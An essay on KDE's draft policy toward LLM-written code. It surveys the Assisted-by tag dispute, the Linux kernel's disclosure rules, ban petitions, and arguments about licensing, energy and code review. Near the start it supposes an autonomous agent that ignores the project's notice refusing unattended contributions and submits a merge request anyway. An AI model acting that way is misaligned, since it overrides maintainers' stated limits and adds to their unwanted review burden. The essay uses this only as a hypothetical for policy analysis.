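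The second is a newcomer who pasted the error message into an LLM and submitted the result. The code is just as good, so it passes the comparison with human work. The maintainer then asks whether anything else in Kate might still be using the closed document, and the newcomer doesn't know. Under the draft, the merge request fails because its author does not understand it. Pasting the question into the LLM and sending back its answer would also break the ban on LLM-written replies.

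The maintainer has reason to reject even a correct fix, because they do not yet know that it is correct. Stopping the search might only hide a deeper fault in how Kate closes documents, and the newcomer's explanation would normally help to rule that out. Without one, the maintainer has to investigate alone. After that, they could write the three lines themselves, and the newcomer would have contributed little more than a bug report.

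The Software Freedom Conservancy recommends that even projects with a total ban treat this newcomer's submission like any technically inadequate first attempt, by welcoming the person and gently explaining why the project cannot accept it. A form letter is enough. Graham's first draft instead let maintainers close or ignore slop merge requests. The Conservancy's approach seems preferable for someone who has made an honest mistake, because a form letter takes little effort and the newcomer may come back with something better. It makes less sense for someone who sends ten such merge requests a week.

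The third sender is an autonomous agent that found the crash in KDE's bug tracker. The draft's notice should stop the agent before it submits anything. If the agent ignores the notice, the maintainer may close the merge request without examining the code, because no human has understood the code and an LLM wrote the description. The agent's operator could still read the fix, test it, learn why it works and submit it with their own description, which would put them in the same position as the expert.

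The Conservancy's advice on agents is nearly the same. It recommends sending "unattended" contributions, which no human has checked, only to an area the project has set aside for them. If there is no such area, contributors should assume the project does not want unattended contributions. Neither Mills nor Goodtech reported that KDE's draft provided for such an area.

The same code therefore gets three different answers. The draft treats a merge request as the start of a working relationship in which someone has to answer questions and later help with fixes.

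### The dispute over the Assisted-by tag

Nothing in KDE's history would show that an LLM wrote the expert's fix. Goodtech reported that the draft rejected the Assisted-by tag as free advertising for the technology giants behind closed models. Zahorodnii had taken the same view on the Qt mailing list in July, arguing that developers do not record which editor they used either.

Three days later Zahorodnii added that, in his experience reviewing KDE changes, the tag had been useful only as advertising. He also thought it could do harm, because reviewers should be thorough whether a human or an LLM wrote the code, and those who get used to being thorough only when they see a tag will miss mistakes elsewhere. Joerg Bornemann, whom Zahorodnii was supporting, thought a developer who did not understand the generated code could also use the tag as an excuse.

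Two others on the Qt list disagreed. Lorn Potter wanted the commit message to identify any medium or large change made with an LLM, to alert reviewers, but he thought submitters must still know what they are submitting. Shawn Rutledge saw disclosure as a matter of honesty when an AI agent had done a good part of the work. He rejected the comparison with an editor and preferred a comparison with older programs that generate code from a formal specification. Developers usually say when code came from such a program.

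Rutledge also thought that people reading the code years later might want to know what its author had been trying to do, and perhaps which version of a model had helped, if that version turned out to make a typical kind of mistake. But he agreed with Zahorodnii that the line Claude added to commits by default, naming itself as co-author, looked too much like an advertisement.

An LLM resembles an editor when it finishes a line the developer was already typing, but it is closer to Rutledge's code generator when it writes the whole change from a one-sentence request. Any disclosure rule has to set a threshold somewhere between these two uses, and the draft avoided that difficulty by rejecting the tag in every case.

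The Software Freedom Conservancy published its recommendations on 18 June, about a month before the Qt discussion. They came from a committee of staff and outside volunteers that it had set up in November 2025. According to the Conservancy's *Facing LLM-gen-AI in FOSS* (2026), the committee's members had come to realise that bans alone were no longer a good strategy. The recommendations are not binding, and their first priority is support for people who reject LLMs.

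On disclosure, though, the Software Freedom Conservancy used its strongest language, calling it "a moral imperative". It said contributors should name the system and version and briefly describe how it helped, in machine-readable form, in the project's commit history. They should also archive their exchanges with the LLM as if they were part of the source code. The Conservancy detests proprietary tools at least as much as KDE does, but its position on disclosure is almost the opposite of KDE's.

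The Conservancy's main reason was that project leaders cannot make good decisions about LLMs without knowing which contributions involved them, and how much. Zahorodnii does not answer this point. A tag that is useless to the person reviewing one change could still help KDE find out, for example, whether LLM-assisted changes cause more crashes than others.

### What happened to the tag in the Linux kernel

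Linux kernel developers had already tried something close to what the Conservancy recommended. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* describes the rules that came with Linux 7.0 in April 2026. They allowed AI-assisted code and held the human submitter accountable for all of it. An AI agent could not add the line certifying a contributor's right to submit a change. Contributors were supposed to add an Assisted-by tag, and leaving it out "may impede the acceptance of your work", according to the patch *docs: add an Assisted-by mention to submitting-patches.rst*.

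The "Assisted-by" tag originally named the model. On 1 July, Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM" because model names gave proprietary companies free advertising and added little or no useful information. Omitting product names resolves the advertising complaint, and KDE could have done so too.

Other objections remained. According to a message accompanying Brauner's patch, at least one maintainer was stripping the tags out before accepting changes. The next day Layton (2026), in *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, proposed dropping the requirement, partly because nobody had explained why the kernel was collecting the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's senior maintainers, explained in a reply that Koolstra (2026) quoted that he wanted only a "signal" that someone was using an LLM,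 and did not care whether contributors made up a name for it. Another participant asked how much help should require a tag, with examples ranging from accepting an LLM's first attempt to carefully reviewing everything it wrote.

By October, about 10% of the 18,533 commits in the coming version, Linux 7.3, had the tag, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Developers believed that actual AI use was much higher. Many contributors did not know about the requirement and others deliberately ignored it, so maintainers could not tell from a missing tag whether AI had been used. Sasha Levin proposed removing the requirement, and Kroah-Hartman now agreed. Laurent Pinchart objected that clear expectations were still necessary even if some people ignored them. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, rejected any ban on particular tools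 and said that developers should understand what they are doing.

Posch (2026) reported in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that the change had been made. Linuxiac pointed out on 16 October that the patch, though supported, was not yet part of the kernel's documentation, so the tag was still formally required.

This was only a partial victory for Zahorodnii, because the kernel's maintainers still want to know about LLM use. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report by the news site LWN of a discussion in which the maintainers suggested disclosing it in the cover letter, which introduces a set of changes to reviewers but does not become part of the code's permanent history. A reply to Layton's proposal in July also noted that contributors should disclose their use of code-generation tools under a separate kernel document. Linuxiac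 reported that this document would not change.

Some kernel reviewers contradicted Zahorodnii's experience. One cared less about statistics than about how to review the change at hand, and said that disclosure gave the necessary signal. Zahorodnii's warning about selective thoroughness is sensible, but reviewers can use disclosure without skimming everything else. For instance, they might ask an LLM user to explain a design choice when they would already be familiar with a long-standing colleague's reasons. Reviewers already pay closer attention to strangers than to colleagues, and they could hardly work otherwise.

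The kernel's experience also counts against the Conservancy's proposal. A history in which most LLM users omit the tag is a poor basis for deciding policy, and it could even be misleading if the people who follow the rule are also the more careful programmers.

### Does the draft hide LLM use?

The draft called for LLM code that nobody could tell from human work, and it rejected the tag that would have identified such code. The obvious objection is that together these rules conceal LLM use. Graham's remarks in 2025 suggest that he was thinking about quality, but contributors who followed the draft perfectly could still leave no trace of the LLM.

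A rule that treats visible signs of AI as signs of failure also discourages disclosure, because contributors who say they used AI invite suspicion they could have avoided by staying silent. KDE developers had said in July that they appreciated it when contributors named their tools in the merge request. The draft, as Mills and Goodtech reported it, gave contributors no reason to do so.

How much this matters depends on who wants the information. A user in the KDE forum thread *How much vibe coding is being used* wanted nothing to do with AI-made software and asked whether KDE would be transparent about it, but the draft offered this person nothing. A programmer tracing a fault in old code would lose a possible clue, though usually not the most important one, since they can still read the faulty lines.

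LPAR raised a more serious legal objection to the kernel's change of course. In the United States, nobody can hold copyright in purely AI-generated material. Copyleft licences such as the kernel's GPL, which require people who distribute changed versions to share their source code, depend on copyright. LPAR argued that if nobody can tell which parts of a program an AI wrote, its developers will be unable to claim any copyright, and companies will be free to distribute their own versions without sharing the source code. The argument would also apply to KDE, which uses copyleft licences too.

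That conclusion goes too far. The US Copyright Office guidance that LPAR quoted lets people claim protection for their own contributions to a partly AI-generated work. KDE has also been writing software for three decades, and its history shows which code is older than these tools. For recent code, missing records could make it harder to prove what a human wrote. The Software Freedom Conservancy insists on disclosure but advises against jumping to conclusions about whether LLMs ruin copyleft. A tag would show KDE where to look for the licence conflicts that Zobel worried about in May 2025, though it would not prevent them.

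The objection holds against the draft as reported, but it does not show that KDE needs the tag. The Kubernetes project, which makes software for running programs across many computers, forbids Assisted-by lines but still requires contributors to disclose AI help, according to a participant in the kernel's discussion of Brauner's patch. The Rust Compiler Development Guide requires contributors to disclose LLM use when they open a merge request, and to write the disclosure without an LLM's help. Either rule would be compatible with Graham's other conditions. The expert in the Kate example could tell the reviewer what they had done in one sentence of the merge request's description, and anyone could find it there later. KDE would at least have asked for disclosure, though some contributors would leave it out, as some left out the kernel's tag.

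## The case for banning generative AI from KDE

In the Kate example, Graham's draft would have allowed the expert's fix. Supporters of a ban would reject all three, because they object to the tool and its makers as well as to careless contributors. KDE for People turned this objection into demands, which Wallen reported in *KDE for People Initiative Calls for AI Ban in Plasma* for Linux Magazine on 25 September.

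The ban would cover "outputs of generative AI tools in code and assets". Assets are the non-code parts of a program, such as icons and wallpapers. Contributors also could not use the tools for merge request descriptions, issues or translations, including .po files, which pair each piece of text in a program with its translation. The petitioners also want KDE to consider its community spaces, to avoid vibe coding, AI topics at Akademy and on Planet KDE, and "more normalization of this practice in the KDE Community".

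Wallen describes this as a ban for Plasma and all its components. On that reading, Krita and Kate could keep making their own rules, although Akademy and Planet KDE belong to the whole community. Graham took the petition as pressure on KDE to ban LLMs and did not mention a limit to Plasma.

Graham's own draft would have met one of the demands, since it barred LLM-written merge request descriptions. The demand about topics is the hardest to defend because it would restrict what contributors may say to each other rather than what enters the software. Taken literally, it would exclude a talk that warns against AI, or a blog post like Graham's of 23 September. The petitioners probably wanted to stop the promotion of AI, but KDE can turn down a talk like the one in Graz without banning a subject.

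KDE for People wants the ban to be based on a "pro-people" view of community and ethics, and on respect for the decades of work in KDE's software. Wallen reports that it points to similar positions at Zig (a programming language), elementary OS (a Linux distribution) and OBS Studio (a video recording and streaming program). It also argues that AI erodes trust, makes code review harder and harms privacy. By Graham's count, few of the signatories were known KDE contributors, but people inside KDE had been making most of these arguments since 2025.

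### KDE Eco's statement

According to Wallen, KDE for People shares the stance of KDE Eco, a KDE initiative that has worked since 2021 to measure, improve and certify the energy efficiency of free software. Wallen quotes KDE Eco as saying that generative AI and LLMs are "not compatible with the values and goals of KDE Eco". KDE Eco's reasons are very high energy and water consumption, rising system requirements that make hardware obsolete too early, and other "very problematic social and political issues".

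It is unclear who issued this statement. Wallen credits KDE Eco as a whole, gives no author or date, and links only to the initiative's front page. A partial search of public sources did not turn up the original. Joseph P. De Veaugh-Geiss signed *End Of 10* in 2025 as KDE Eco's project and community manager, but nothing connects him personally with the statement.

De Veaugh-Geiss had earlier taken a milder position. In the mailing-list thread *Interest in building an LLM frontend for KDE*, he thought it worth measuring, where possible, how much energy the models need for training and use, and telling users the result. He wrote that tools that consume so much energy should be off by default, or at least have settings that keep their power use low. If the sentence in Linux Magazine is KDE Eco's considered position, the initiative has hardened its position considerably since then.

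The sentence is also narrower than the petition. It concerns the goals of KDE Eco, which does not set the rules for KDE's code, and it contains no call for a ban. Still, it would be awkward for KDE to host an initiative for efficient software while welcoming a technology that the initiative considers incompatible with its purpose.

### Energy, water and hardware

The hardware argument is a natural one for KDE Eco. De Veaugh-Geiss promoted the End of 10 campaign, which encourages people to install Linux on older computers instead of throwing them away. Software that needs a newer machine works against that goal.

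But this part of the argument applies much more to AI features than to AI-written code. A Plasma built around a personal AI model, as Brucherseifer and Mühlig proposed, might well be too demanding for an old laptop, but the same laptop runs the three-line fix for Kate equally well whoever wrote it. The link between AI coding and hardware is indirect. Graham objected that the specialised chips used for LLMs have taken over production lines and made ordinary computers much more expensive.

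Concerns about electricity and water apply directly to coding, since every request to an LLM uses some of both. Neither KDE Eco's sentence nor Graham's post gives a figure, and a partial search found no measurement from 2025 or 2026 of the energy used by AI coding. To produce a useful one, researchers would have to separate line completion from agents that work on a problem for hours, count failed attempts, and decide how much of the energy used to train the model to include.

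The closest argument from 2026 is about money rather than energy. In *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs*, Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl (2026) argued on behalf of Codeberg, a non-profit that hosts code, that LLMs are very costly and that people who never subscribe to them also end up paying. They may be right, but their argument doesn't show how much energy a KDE ban would save. The saving would presumably be tiny compared with the industry's energy use, so the case for a ban on these grounds has to rest on principle.

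KDE users and developers argued about this in April 2026, in the forum thread *(Sorry to bring up a contentious topic) KDE & AI/LLM policy*. One participant opposed a ban, arguing that the harms come from particular companies and their decisions about infrastructure, and that someone who runs a small model on their own computer to find a bug is not meaningfully responsible for Microsoft's data centres. Another answered that somebody still has to train the small model, and that most people will use ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude anyway. Brown (2026), in *Vanishing Trick*, a magazine article on AI features in KDE's programs, draws a distinction similar to the first participant's, arguing that people should shun the polluted water, the excessive carbon footprint and the manipulated hardware prices more than AI itself.

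In the same thread, Graham wrote that he was upset about the use of resources, and that greater efficiency would not help because people would use the models more, an effect economists call Jevons' paradox. He responded to the ban with a broader moral argument. He asked whether people fly, eat meat, or own a south-facing roof without enough solar panels. Everyone makes such compromises, and he thought it hypocritical to call one's own minor and necessary while condemning other people's.

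This is a good argument against hounding a colleague who uses Claude. It is weaker against a rule, because a community can give up one avoidable harm without claiming to be blameless otherwise. One contributor made roughly this point when he said that he was culpable in other ways, but that not using these tools was a very easy battle to win. It is easy for him, but a developer who has come to rely on an LLM would find it about as hard as Graham's readers would find giving up their flights to Akademy.

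### Training on other people's work

Companies trained their models on enormous amounts of text and code, mostly without asking the people who wrote it. Free-software developers had already let everyone, including companies, use their code, but many asked in return that people who build on it share the result. They particularly object to finding their code inside models whose makers share very little.

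Collecting training data also costs free-software projects money. A participant in the April thread thought LLMs were incompatible with the line in KDE's code of conduct about supporting others in the community, because AI companies flood these projects' servers with requests when they collect data. Graham later called this behaviour economic free riding and said it raises hosting costs and slows the sites down for people.

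Felix Ernst, who in 2025 had wanted to advertise Plasma as "free of AI", said he could support a model if the licences of all its training data allowed such use, because the copyright holders would then have given some sort of consent. He named CC0, which waives an author's rights as far as the law allows, and the WTFPL, which permits anything. The objection to energy use would still apply to such a model.

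Another participant in the 2025 discussion wanted to separate the objections further. They argued that KDE had reasons to worry about licensing, poor contributions, wasted time and excessive computing power, but that "AI" was at best a proxy for these problems and at worst a wedge issue that could drive away valued contributors like Jin Liu, who had said that Copilot played a part in most of his work. They said KDE should first see whether it could ban the problems themselves.

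That works for wasted time, which a maintainer can see, but not for unlicensed training, which happened before the contributor opened the program. KDE can ban only the use of models made that way. Some people in the April thread therefore argued that the models exist and nobody can undo the damage. The reply was that companies are still training new ones. That seems right, although it is hard to believe they would train fewer because KDE had stopped accepting the output.

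Graham opposed a ban, although he thought the theft of creators' work was "beyond the pale", even as someone who had never believed much in copyright. He thought no court would shut the AI industry down, because governments depend on it for growth and military power, and he concluded that refusing to take part would achieve little. Someone who wants a ban out of solidarity with writers, artists and journalists, as one participant did, could accept that forecast and still refuse.

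The counter-argument posted in the thread was that solidarity would also justify refusing code written on Windows, out of solidarity with Microsoft's users, and KDE doesn't do that. The comparison is not very close. The complaint about LLMs is that the code they generate may reproduce other people's work, and writing a program on Windows doesn't copy any of Windows into it.

### Unclear licences and copyleft

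Whether it does come out again is also a legal question, and copyleft makes that question especially important to KDE. A company must share the source code of its changed versions only if somebody owns the original code and has agreed to license it on copyleft terms.

LLM-written code may fail on either count. If nobody owns it, the duty cannot be enforced for that part of the program. Somebody else may own it if the model has reproduced code from its training data. If the owner's licence conflicts with KDE's, KDE has no right to distribute the code. Even very permissive licences usually require the author's copyright notice to stay with the code, and an LLM can omit the notice.

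The person who opened the April thread worried about copying. They linked to a study that, as they read it, put plagiarism by LLMs at 2 to 5% even when nobody provokes it, and to an article that put it at about 10%. Another study suggested that the models producing the best text also memorise the most. They added that they were not a lawyer and might be misreading all of this. These findings are weak evidence of KDE's risk, since at least the last one is about prose. Copying is also less of a worry in a three-line fix, which any two programmers might write the same way, than in a long and distinctive function.

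Their better point was that the wiki page tells contributors to check the licences of what they bring in, which may be impossible for LLM output without access to the entire training data. Unlike most objections to LLM code, this one is just as strong when an expert is in charge. The expert who sent the fix for Kate can test every line and still not know whether it matches code in someone else's program. In May 2025 Zobel had wagered that 99.999% of people using AI tools would not know where the code came from or what its licence was.

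One reply in the thread was that contributors are responsible for what they commit, so anyone who thinks the check is impossible should not use an LLM. People could also copy code into a merge request by hand without KDE noticing. The questioner asked whether the policy was "faith-based", and thought that KDE, not each contributor, should judge whether LLMs were compatible with its rules. The comparison with copying by hand fails in one respect, because an LLM user, unlike someone copying by hand, may not know that they have copied code.

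Another participant wanted KDE to protect itself by saying "None allowed", so that the blame would fall on any contributor who broke the rule. A ban might well help KDE show that it had acted in good faith, but it would not give KDE any right to copied code, which developers would still have to find and replace.

Other projects have drawn different conclusions from the same uncertainty. Goodtech reported that the developers of GCC, the GNU project's compilers, refuse significant amounts of LLM-written code on legal grounds, while Debian, a widely used Linux distribution, allows it and does not require contributors to declare it. The developers of QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, decline contributions they believe include AI-generated content. The Software Freedom Conservancy (2026) warned against hasty conclusions about copyleft in its June recommendations, which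 it described as the result of four years' work. The law on LLM-written code in copyleft projects remained unsettled in 2026, and KDE has no authority for treating the question as settled either way.

On 19 April, the day after the forum thread began, Krita's maintainer Halla Rempt declared a moratorium until October on using AI to code Krita and on discussing it. Rempt (2026) would have preferred a complete ban, but wrote in *Moratorium on the use of AI for coding* that others on the team were more favourable to AI and there was no consensus. Rempt thought that by October the copyright question might be clearer, somebody might have reduced the environmental damage, or a number of AI providers might have gone broke.

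### Dependence on AI companies

Some supporters think objections to the companies behind generative AI are enough to justify a ban. A participant in the April thread objected that people with "very unsavory agendas" were pushing the technology. The Software Freedom Conservancy announced its recommendations on social media as practical help for both people who reject LLMs and people who use them. One reader, tired of attempts to see both sides, called them "the Chuck Schumer of generative AI recommendations", referring to the American senator.

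Graham agrees about the companies, which he called "really bad". In April he predicted that the AI bubble would burst, that the models would become five times as expensive to use, and that free offers for free-software projects would turn into invitations to talk to the sales department. A supporter of a ban could cite this prediction. If KDE's developers get used to a service and its owner then charges for it or withdraws it, volunteers will be among the first who cannot pay. Graham wanted KDE to use the tools strategically while they were cheap and keep the skills its developers gained from them. This assumes that developers would learn from the tools and not forget how to work without them.

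The usual reply is that nobody has to pay an AI company, because some models run on a developer's own computer. De Veaugh-Geiss had made a more careful version of this argument in the thread on an LLM program. He suggested that KDE might adopt something similar to the traffic-light ratings that Nextcloud, which makes software for storing and sharing files, gives AI tools. The ratings depend on whether the software is open source, for training as well as for use, whether people can freely obtain the model and run it themselves, and whether the training data is available and free to use.

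A model that passed all three tests would free KDE from dependence on its maker and remove much of the secrecy about training. A complete ban would treat it the same as Claude or ChatGPT. One of the ban's supporters in the April thread wanted no LLM-generated code, documentation, images, sound or translations, but would tolerate AI in code review and in sorting bug reports. For those uses she preferred a local and perhaps open-source model whose training data contained no leaked proprietary code. KDE could also revisit the policy if more ethical models appeared.

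### Trust and the human side of making software

The participant who asked in April for a full ban had many reasons, but his main one was that generative AI "is erasing the humanity of whatever it touches". In his view, it takes in what people have made and "soullessly regurgitates" it. He wanted KDE to take an ethical stand for a more human world.

The reply in the thread was that this is a philosophical claim rather than a demonstrated harm. KDE has never cared whether a contributor used an editor with completion or found the answer on a website, if the result was good and properly licensed. A volunteer who drafts documentation with AI, edits it and takes responsibility for it is likewise using a tool. A ban would also most hurt people who struggle to write English, neurodivergent contributors who need help navigating unfamiliar code, and hobbyists with little time.

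KDE is also a community, however, and somebody involved with Dolphin, its file manager, described the practical effects of LLMs on that community in the forum discussion *This Week in Plasma*. They argued that LLMs can increase the number of changes people submit far more than the number of reviewers, who come from among the contributors who have learned the code. If newcomers rely on an LLM instead of learning the code themselves, KDE will have more to review and, in a few years, fewer people able to review it. The first merge request made with an LLM in Dolphin was bad, and its author closed it after putting in less effort than the reviewer. The writer also said that working with an LLM takes the fun out of programming, which matters in a community that depends on volunteers.

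This harm can be demonstrated, or at least KDE could look for it in its own records. But the writer liked the Linux distribution Fedora's policy on AI-assisted contributions, so the argument had not led them to support a ban. Graham shares the worry and thought the loss of skills was particularly relevant to KDE. He proposed requiring contributors to understand and explain their own work. That would protect the supply of reviewers quite well if newcomers complied, but it would not help someone who simply wants to make software with other people and without AI.

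Users' trust is also at stake. In the forum thread *Will Kwin include Claude LLM generated code?*, a user asking about KWin, Plasma's window manager, did not want LLM code in free software, "no matter if slop or not", and least of all in main components. They had read that KDE rejected such code for ethical reasons and strongly agreed, but KDE had never made that decision for its code in general. Another user claimed, without giving a source, that well over half of people want nothing to do with AI.

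Krita may have more to lose from allowing LLM code than the rest of KDE. Rempt warned that if the team explicitly allowed AI for coding, there would be "a furious backlash from our users and supporters", and urged the team not to underestimate how much artists hate AI. Artists may have watched image generators imitate their work, and they can feel betrayed when the developers of their painting program use related technology, even if careful review ensures that the code is sound. This is a good reason to keep LLM code out of Krita, but it doesn't mean KDE must also keep it out of a program that configures printers.

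### Petridis's policy for GNOME

The most developed version of the case came from outside KDE, in the policy Petridis wanted for GNOME. It starts from the principle that GNOME's first priority is the social and human aspects of making software together. It would therefore forbid using LLMs to create or modify anything submitted to GNOME or hosted on its servers. Contributors might have to prove that their code complies, and GNOME might ban people who try to get around the rule.

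This was a personal proposal. The person asking in the GNOME forum thread *Does GNOME has an official stance on LLM usage?* knew only of the rule for Loupe, the image viewer that Lahtinen had held up as an example in 2025, and of its adoption by libadwaita, a GNOME software library. Petridis's rule has no exceptions, whereas *Loupe no longer allows generative AI contributions* calls for a categorical stance against AI but makes an exception for uses that immediately help people with their lives.

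Petridis based his argument on GNOME's purpose and deliberately left out the damage to society, workers and the environment, which he thought went without saying. He wrote that GNOME is a group of people who enjoy achieving together what they could not do alone, and that the software is almost a by-product. He did not think talented young people would spend their free time reviewing chatbot output for the benefit of a few corporations. Companies had already abandoned whole parts of GNOME on a whim, and he would rather look for the next hundred people who each give a little time than hope that companies will keep paying ten overworked engineers.

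This argument has a great advantage over the petition. Better data centres, a court ruling or a model trained only on licensed data could each weaken one of the other arguments for a ban, but none would weaken this one. People who think LLM-written code is good can also accept it. Petridis's rule covers how contributors make things and leaves them free to talk about AI, so a conference talk praising LLMs would not break it if the talk was written without AI.

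Petridis's example guidelines fit the rule less well. Under these guidelines, contributors should understand and explain their changes, solve the underlying problem and not just its symptoms, respect other people's time, and not let a chatbot speak for them. The expert from the Kate example does all of that and still breaks the rule. Petridis calls LLM-generated submissions "careless", which is fair for many of them, but his guidelines would identify the careless ones without a ban.

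Petridis admits that the policy cannot be enforced ("You can not"). He expects people to keep sending LLM-generated code, and sees the policy as a way to tell them that GNOME does not welcome it. In KDE's April thread, one opponent of a ban had argued that unenforceable rules breed disrespect, and that an ethical stand belongs in a statement of principles such as KDE's manifesto or code of conduct. People who ignored it there would face social disapproval. Petridis wants something similar, but he would keep the power to throw people out.

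In July, Codeberg's members declared LLMs incompatible with responsibly creating and maintaining free software, but the rule they adopted, by 358 votes to 144 with 14 abstentions, prohibits only "vibe-coded" projects. KDE could do the same, which would let the community condemn the technology without having to decide whether an LLM had suggested each clean three-line fix.

In the April thread, one supporter of a ban on LLM code still thought a rule like Petridis's was the more practical choice, because it is easier to understand than a vague guideline, need not cover research or analysis, and can be lifted at any time. He added that without a ban, some contributors assume KDE endorses heavy use of AI. His point about lifting the ban deserved more attention. KDE could drop a ban quickly, but if it accepted LLM-written code for three years and then learned that a court considered some of it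 stolen, its developers would have to work out which code that was. Under Graham's draft, they would have little evidence to identify it, because the history would contain no Assisted-by tags.

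## The case for judging the code alone, and for using AI more

The people who opposed a ban wanted different things from KDE. Some wanted reviewers to judge every change by the usual standards, without a special rule for LLMs. Graham also wanted KDE to use AI itself, above all for reviewing code. Brucherseifer and Mühlig, the speakers at Akademy, wanted to build AI into the desktop. People arguing online in September often treated these views as one pro-AI position, but a developer who lets Copilot finish a line of code may not want a desktop that analyzes what its user does.

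### Review as the only test

In the forum thread of April 2026, *(Sorry to bring up a contentious topic) KDE & AI/LLM policy*, one participant saw "no problem to be solved here". The participant argued that reviewers already rejected most merge requests from people who used LLMs badly, because the changes did not work or the author could not justify the design. Skilled users would escape notice anyway, so a ban would only encourage them to lie. The participant thought the March wiki page was enough.

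A longer post in the same thread proposed a procedure for this. Contributors would certify that their work is properly licensed, and reviewers would apply the same quality standard to every contribution. If an LLM-generated change was poor or legally dubious, KDE would reject it for that reason.

Harald Sitter had doubted from the start that a new rule would help. When Lahtinen asked in May 2025 for an official sign against slop, Sitter replied that the senders "may as well ignore the sign", since they had already ignored the code of conduct, which asks people to be considerate, and the obvious courtesy of not wasting other people's time.

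This argument is convincing about KDE's code, but it leaves out the reviewers' time. A reviewer may have spent an evening on a merge request that fails review. When slop flooded in that summer, review presumably still kept most of it out of the code, but the work was wearing reviewers down.

A ban would have drawbacks too. Ilya Bizyaev, who had used AI models to help modernise KDE's Russian website, wrote that he was unlikely to spend ten times as long on such tedious work if KDE banned them.

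The lack of a clear rule also held back contributors KDE had little reason to worry about. Wang Gary, a regular contributor, had tried AI tools in his own projects and in others that allowed them, and had mostly found them helpful. He kept them out of his KDE work until the community agreed on what it would allow. The uncertainty did less to restrain people sending slop, who used AI without waiting for a rule.

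Jakob Petsovits wanted a rule about licences instead of one about AI. He liked the Linux kernel's "sign-off", in which contributors state under their own name that the kernel project can distribute their code under the GPL. A similar rule at KDE would exclude contributions from anyone who could not give this assurance. He thought it would keep out vibe-coded work and still allow uses of AI too trivial for copyright to matter.

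Such a rule would still affect LLM users more than others, because someone who wrote a function by hand usually knows where it came from, and someone who had an LLM write it often can't. An honest contributor might sign for a line that Copilot completed but not for a thousand generated lines, though a careless one would sign for both.

### Copilot and ordinary autocompletion

Jin Liu, who let Copilot type about 70% of his code and commit messages, complicated the argument for banning the tools. He compared it with ordinary autocompletion, and a week later he gave examples. When he typed one branch of an "if" statement, Copilot filled in the other, and when he typed the first half of a long function call, it supplied the rest. "My brain spends a lot less time waiting for my fingers," he wrote.

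Liu also compared Copilot with Chinese input methods. Keyboards don't have a key for every Chinese character, so people usually type the sound of a word and the software predicts which characters they want. According to Liu, this software had used language models for three decades, and today's large models differed only in accuracy. He said every Chinese sentence he typed was "by AI" in the very broad sense that some people on the list were using.

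The comparison works well on the question of who decides what the code does. Suppose Kate's maintainer already knows that the search must stop when the document closes. They type the condition, and Copilot supplies the line that stops the search. The maintainer worked out the fix and can explain it to a reviewer. The newcomer who pasted an error message into an LLM had no fix in mind, so they had nothing to compare the result with.

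The comparison works less well on where the text comes from. Traditional completion in an editor mostly offers names that already exist in the program or its libraries, and an input method turns the user's own words into characters. Copilot can compose whole lines from patterns in other people's code, so the objections about licences and training data apply to it and hardly at all to the older tools. Zobel told Liu that convenience did not matter "in the slightest" if he could not verify the code's original licence. In the April thread, another participant doubted that even AI autocompletion was safe.

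Liu replied to Zobel that he did not think fewer than ten lines of code were "licensable". He is probably right about most of his completions, since there are few sensible ways to write the second half of a function call. But copyright depends on originality, and no general rule exempts code under ten lines. A short, ingenious calculation might be protected even though forty lines of ordinary settings would not be.

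According to press accounts, Graham's draft banned LLM-written text in commit messages, so it would have allowed Liu's code but not all of his messages. Liu would have had to turn Copilot off while writing them, or KDE would have had to decide how many words Copilot could complete before a message counted as LLM-written.

The exchange between Liu and Zobel soon became personal. Zobel wrote that a lot of people clearly did not care about theft or the environment. "Insult taken," Liu answered, and asked whether this was KDE's official stance. Zobel said he had not been referring specifically to Liu or to KDE contributors. By then Liu had said he would probably leave KDE if it banned his way of working, and he wanted KDE to state explicitly whether it would ban it.

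### Waiting for the courts

Zahorodnii's advice to "sit it out" until the law was settled would have left Liu without an answer. It was reasonable for developers who are not lawyers, but KDE keeps accepting code while it waits, so the amount of code it might have to check or replace grows.

KDE's developers also disagreed about what the courts would decide. Albert Vaca Cintora expected AI training to count as fair use, an American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. If it didn't already, he thought it soon would, because AI's benefits to society were too large. Christoph Cullmann replied that this would end copyright protection, which he said was what companies hoping to get rich from AI wanted. A user commenting on *This Week in Plasma* worried about proprietary code in the training data, since nobody knew whether the output counted as a derivative of it.

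Cullmann's conclusion goes too far, because a court could let a company train a model on a program and still forbid people to distribute copies of the program. Likewise, a ruling that training is fair use would help KDE less than Vaca Cintora hoped, because it would not protect a contributor whose LLM had reproduced somebody else's function. Also, KDE e.V. is a German association, and German law has no general fair-use rule.

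### AI for reviewing code

In the April thread, Graham listed many things he disliked about AI. He feared that people would lose their skills and that code would change faster than anyone could understand it, and he found all AI-generated art awful. He still opposed a ban on all or most AI-related contributions, because he wanted KDE to use some of the tools "strategically and defensively".

His main example was code review. KDE was always critically short of reviewers, he wrote, and nobody enjoyed the work. AI could be quite good at pointing out obvious mistakes and small, subtle bugs. Developers could laugh at a stupid suggestion and click "Resolve" to close the comment, or learn from a good one and become better engineers.

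He thought AI might also help with bug reports. It could correct a wrong version number, move a misfiled report to the right category, or ask someone to clean up a junk report and attach a backtrace, which shows what a program was doing when it crashed.

Using AI to review code avoids several objections to LLM-written code. A person still writes the change and can explain it, and the review adds no code of uncertain origin unless the author pastes in a suggested fix. The objections to energy use and to AI companies remain, but at least one supporter of a ban was willing to tolerate AI in review and bug sorting.

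Wang's experience supports Graham. He had used an AI service to review code he had written entirely by hand, and it caught problems that are easy to miss. It was especially helpful with custom proxy models in Qt, which sort or filter data before a program displays it and are tricky to get right. Another tool simplified his code, and he sometimes learned about useful functions from it. This was one developer's impression in May 2025, but it concerned the kind of code KDE's developers write, and the models have improved greatly since.

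A user who tried something similar on KWin had less success. In the KDE forum thread *Can AI help Kwin developers*, the user reported giving an AI model five of KWin's source files. Within minutes it returned dozens of potential bugs, none of them grave, which the user could not judge. One participant replied, "Please do not report AI bugs." Another said that such tools are useful essentially only to the code's developers, who can tell good output from bad, and suggested using AI to find duplicate bug reports instead.

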